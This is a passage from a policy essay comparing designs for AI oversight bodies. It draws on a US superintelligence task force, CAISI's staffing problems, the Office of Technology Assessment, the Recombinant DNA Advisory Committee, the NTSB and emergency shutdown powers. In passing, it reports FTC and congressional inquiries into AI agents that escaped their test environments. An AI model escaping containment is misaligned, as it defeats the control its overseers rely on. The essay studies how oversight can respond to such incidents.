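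The Force's powers were unclear at first. Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, reported that it had no statutory authority or budget, though the White House later said Trump had formally established it. According to DiMolfetta (2026), in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, the Force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, so its report is unlikely before February 2027.

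One member, Ferguson, also has a possible conflict of interest that isn't financial. Stan reports that Ferguson's agency, the FTC, is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR over agents that escaped their test environments, while the Force is supposed to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies. The investigation may help Ferguson understand the incidents, but companies may be less candid with the Force if they think the FTC will learn what they say.

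A board of generalists depends on its specialists, and it typically fails by losing them or no longer hearing from them. The obvious source of advice for the Force is the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which the government has renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the center gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart. In April the government hired a director and fired that person within days. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that the next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. The head of the center's parent institute has been in charge since.

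The center has also stopped publishing its findings on how safely AI systems perform, and in August Congress began asking why. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, described a plan to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House. Critics told the Associated Press they feared political interference with the center's findings. Others thought being closer to the president could bring more influence and money. Both could happen, since advisers may have more influence in private, where outsiders can't check whether officials followed their advice.

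The government is hiring specialists elsewhere. The White House's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directed Kupor's office to recruit more cybersecurity specialists. It assigned work on the secure deployment of advanced models to the Treasury and two security agencies. People hired this way would know a lot about intrusions, but not necessarily about how training shapes a model's behaviour.

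The US Congress once had its own technical advisers at the Office of Technology Assessment, which opened in the 1970s. Its board had six Republicans and six Democrats, drawn equally from the Senate and the House. The staff wrote about 750 reports, which usually set out policy options instead of recommending one. Critics said the reports took too long, and some Republicans thought the office was biased, partly because it had doubted that President Reagan's planned missile defence would work. A new Republican majority closed the office in 1995, saving about $22 million a year.

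The closure shows that a balanced board and a policy of not making recommendations may not protect technical staff whose findings are unwelcome, but it does not show whether the office's work was good. A fixed term for the chief scientist and a legal duty to publish would give such staff more protection, although a legislature can repeal both.

### Reserved seats for lay people

The Cambridge board showed that residents could make useful additions to scientists' rules, but it finished its work in a few months. The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, which advised the US National Institutes of Health on the same research, is a longer test of a mixed panel. It began in 1974 with only scientists, then added a political scientist and an ethicist. In 1978 the health secretary, Joseph Califano, enlarged it to 25 members and reserved about a third of the seats for people from fields such as law,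 ethics, public health and the environment. Sheldon Krimsky, who had served on the Cambridge board, became a member.

The committee kept relaxing its rules as evidence of safety accumulated, and the new members did not block the research. They also did more than approve what the scientists wanted. In the 1980s, when doctors proposed to alter patients' genes, the ethicist LeRoy Walters chaired the group that drew up questions for them about how they would choose patients, obtain consent and protect privacy, as well as whether the treatment was safe. This is only suggestive evidence that the reserved seats made a difference, because scientists alone might have asked the same questions and there was no committee of scientists to compare.

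Most of the new members were professionals from other fields, not lay people in the ordinary sense. An AI panel that followed this example might include a hospital manager, a union official and a judge, who would know things about the consequences of a failure that AI researchers do not.

Lay members can easily end up with little influence. If two of nine members are lay people, the other seven can outvote them every time. Lay members may also defer to specialists on questions of value that they are just as qualified to judge. Seats for "the public" can go to people with a cause, since they are the most willing to give up their evenings. Cambridge avoided the first two problems by having no geneticists on its board.

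A mixed panel also can't judge incidents that nobody reports to it. After 18-year-old Jesse Gelsinger died in a gene therapy trial in 1999, the National Institutes of Health asked researchers who used the same type of virus about other patients, and learned of 691 serious adverse events. The rules required prompt reporting, but researchers had reported only 39 of the events promptly. Enforcing the reporting rules might have helped, but changing the committee's members would not have.

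### Experts estimate, officials decide

One reason to divide the work is that skill at estimating a risk gives nobody special authority to decide how much risk other people should bear. The European Union uses a version of this design. Its rules provide for a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts, who can formally alert the Commission's AI Office if they suspect that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The Commission then decides what to do. In 2025, by the Commission's count, the AI Office itself had a mixed staff of more than 125, including technology specialists, lawyers and economists.

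Nuclear regulation shows how officials could do their half of the work. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose members the president appoints, decided that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to nearby residents' risk of sudden death from other accidents. Engineers can compare a plant's calculated risk with this limit, and anyone who thinks the limit is too high knows that the commission is responsible for it. For loss of control of AI, however, there is no accepted risk calculation to compare with a limit.

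The two halves are also hard to separate. Suppose nine experts estimate the chance that the electricity company will lose control of an AI system that runs its whole network. Seven say 0.5% and two say 8%. Officials have set a limit of 1%. The system passes if the median estimate is used, which is 0.5%, but fails if the average is used, which is about 2.2%. Whoever chooses between the median and the average decides whether the company may use the system, though the choice looks like a technicality. Officials should therefore see all nine estimates and the reasons for the two high ones.

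A committee of the US National Research Council considered this design in *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983). It recommended a clear distinction between assessing risks and deciding what to do about them, but advised against putting the two jobs in separate organisations. Assessors need to know which options officials are considering, or their work may not be relevant to the decision.

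When the division fails, each side can use the other to avoid responsibility. Officials can quote only the estimates that suit them, as British politicians did during the BSE crisis, or claim that "the science" made a decision for them. Experts who want a system banned and know the limit can nudge their estimates upwards. Publishing individual estimates before officials announce a decision would make both harder, as would asking officials to set the limit before they see any estimates.

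### Investigation and emergencies

Oversight bodies have different jobs, so a design that suits one may not suit another. In *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents*, written for the Brennan Center for Justice, an American law and policy institute, Toh (2026) argues that the government must evaluate systemic failures to inform meaningful regulation. Congress can subpoena documents and witnesses, a power that AISI lacks and that could have helped METR's investigators at OpenAI.

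Critics of regulation could object that holding an inquiry in order to write new rules means choosing the remedy before finding the cause. It is also doubtful whether Congress is the right investigator, since control of its committees changes after elections and their members have little time for technical detail. But Congress could start at once, and evidence could be lost while waiting for a specialised agency.

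The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the United States, would be a good model for a permanent investigator. By law, no more than three of its five members can belong to the same party, and at least three must have technical or professional expertise in fields such as safety engineering or transport regulation. The board identifies probable causes and makes recommendations but does not write or enforce the rules, so it is free to criticise the regulator. A technical majority is easier to justify on an investigative body than on one that decides how much risk the public should accept.

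Preventing failures requires a wider range of people. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) recommends that governments examine where an organisation will use an AI system and what tools and permissions the system will have. An AI engineer can say what an agent could do with access to a power grid's controls, but a grid operator is more likely to know what else would fail as a result and whether the agent needs that access.

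None of the four designs suits an emergency if the whole body has to meet before anyone can act. AISI's staff stopped their tests within an hour of an alert, while the Cambridge board took four months. An oversight body could authorize on-call security staff to suspend a system for a day or two, and require accountable officials to approve anything longer. Staff would need to know in advance what they may shut down, and that nobody will punish them for a false alarm.
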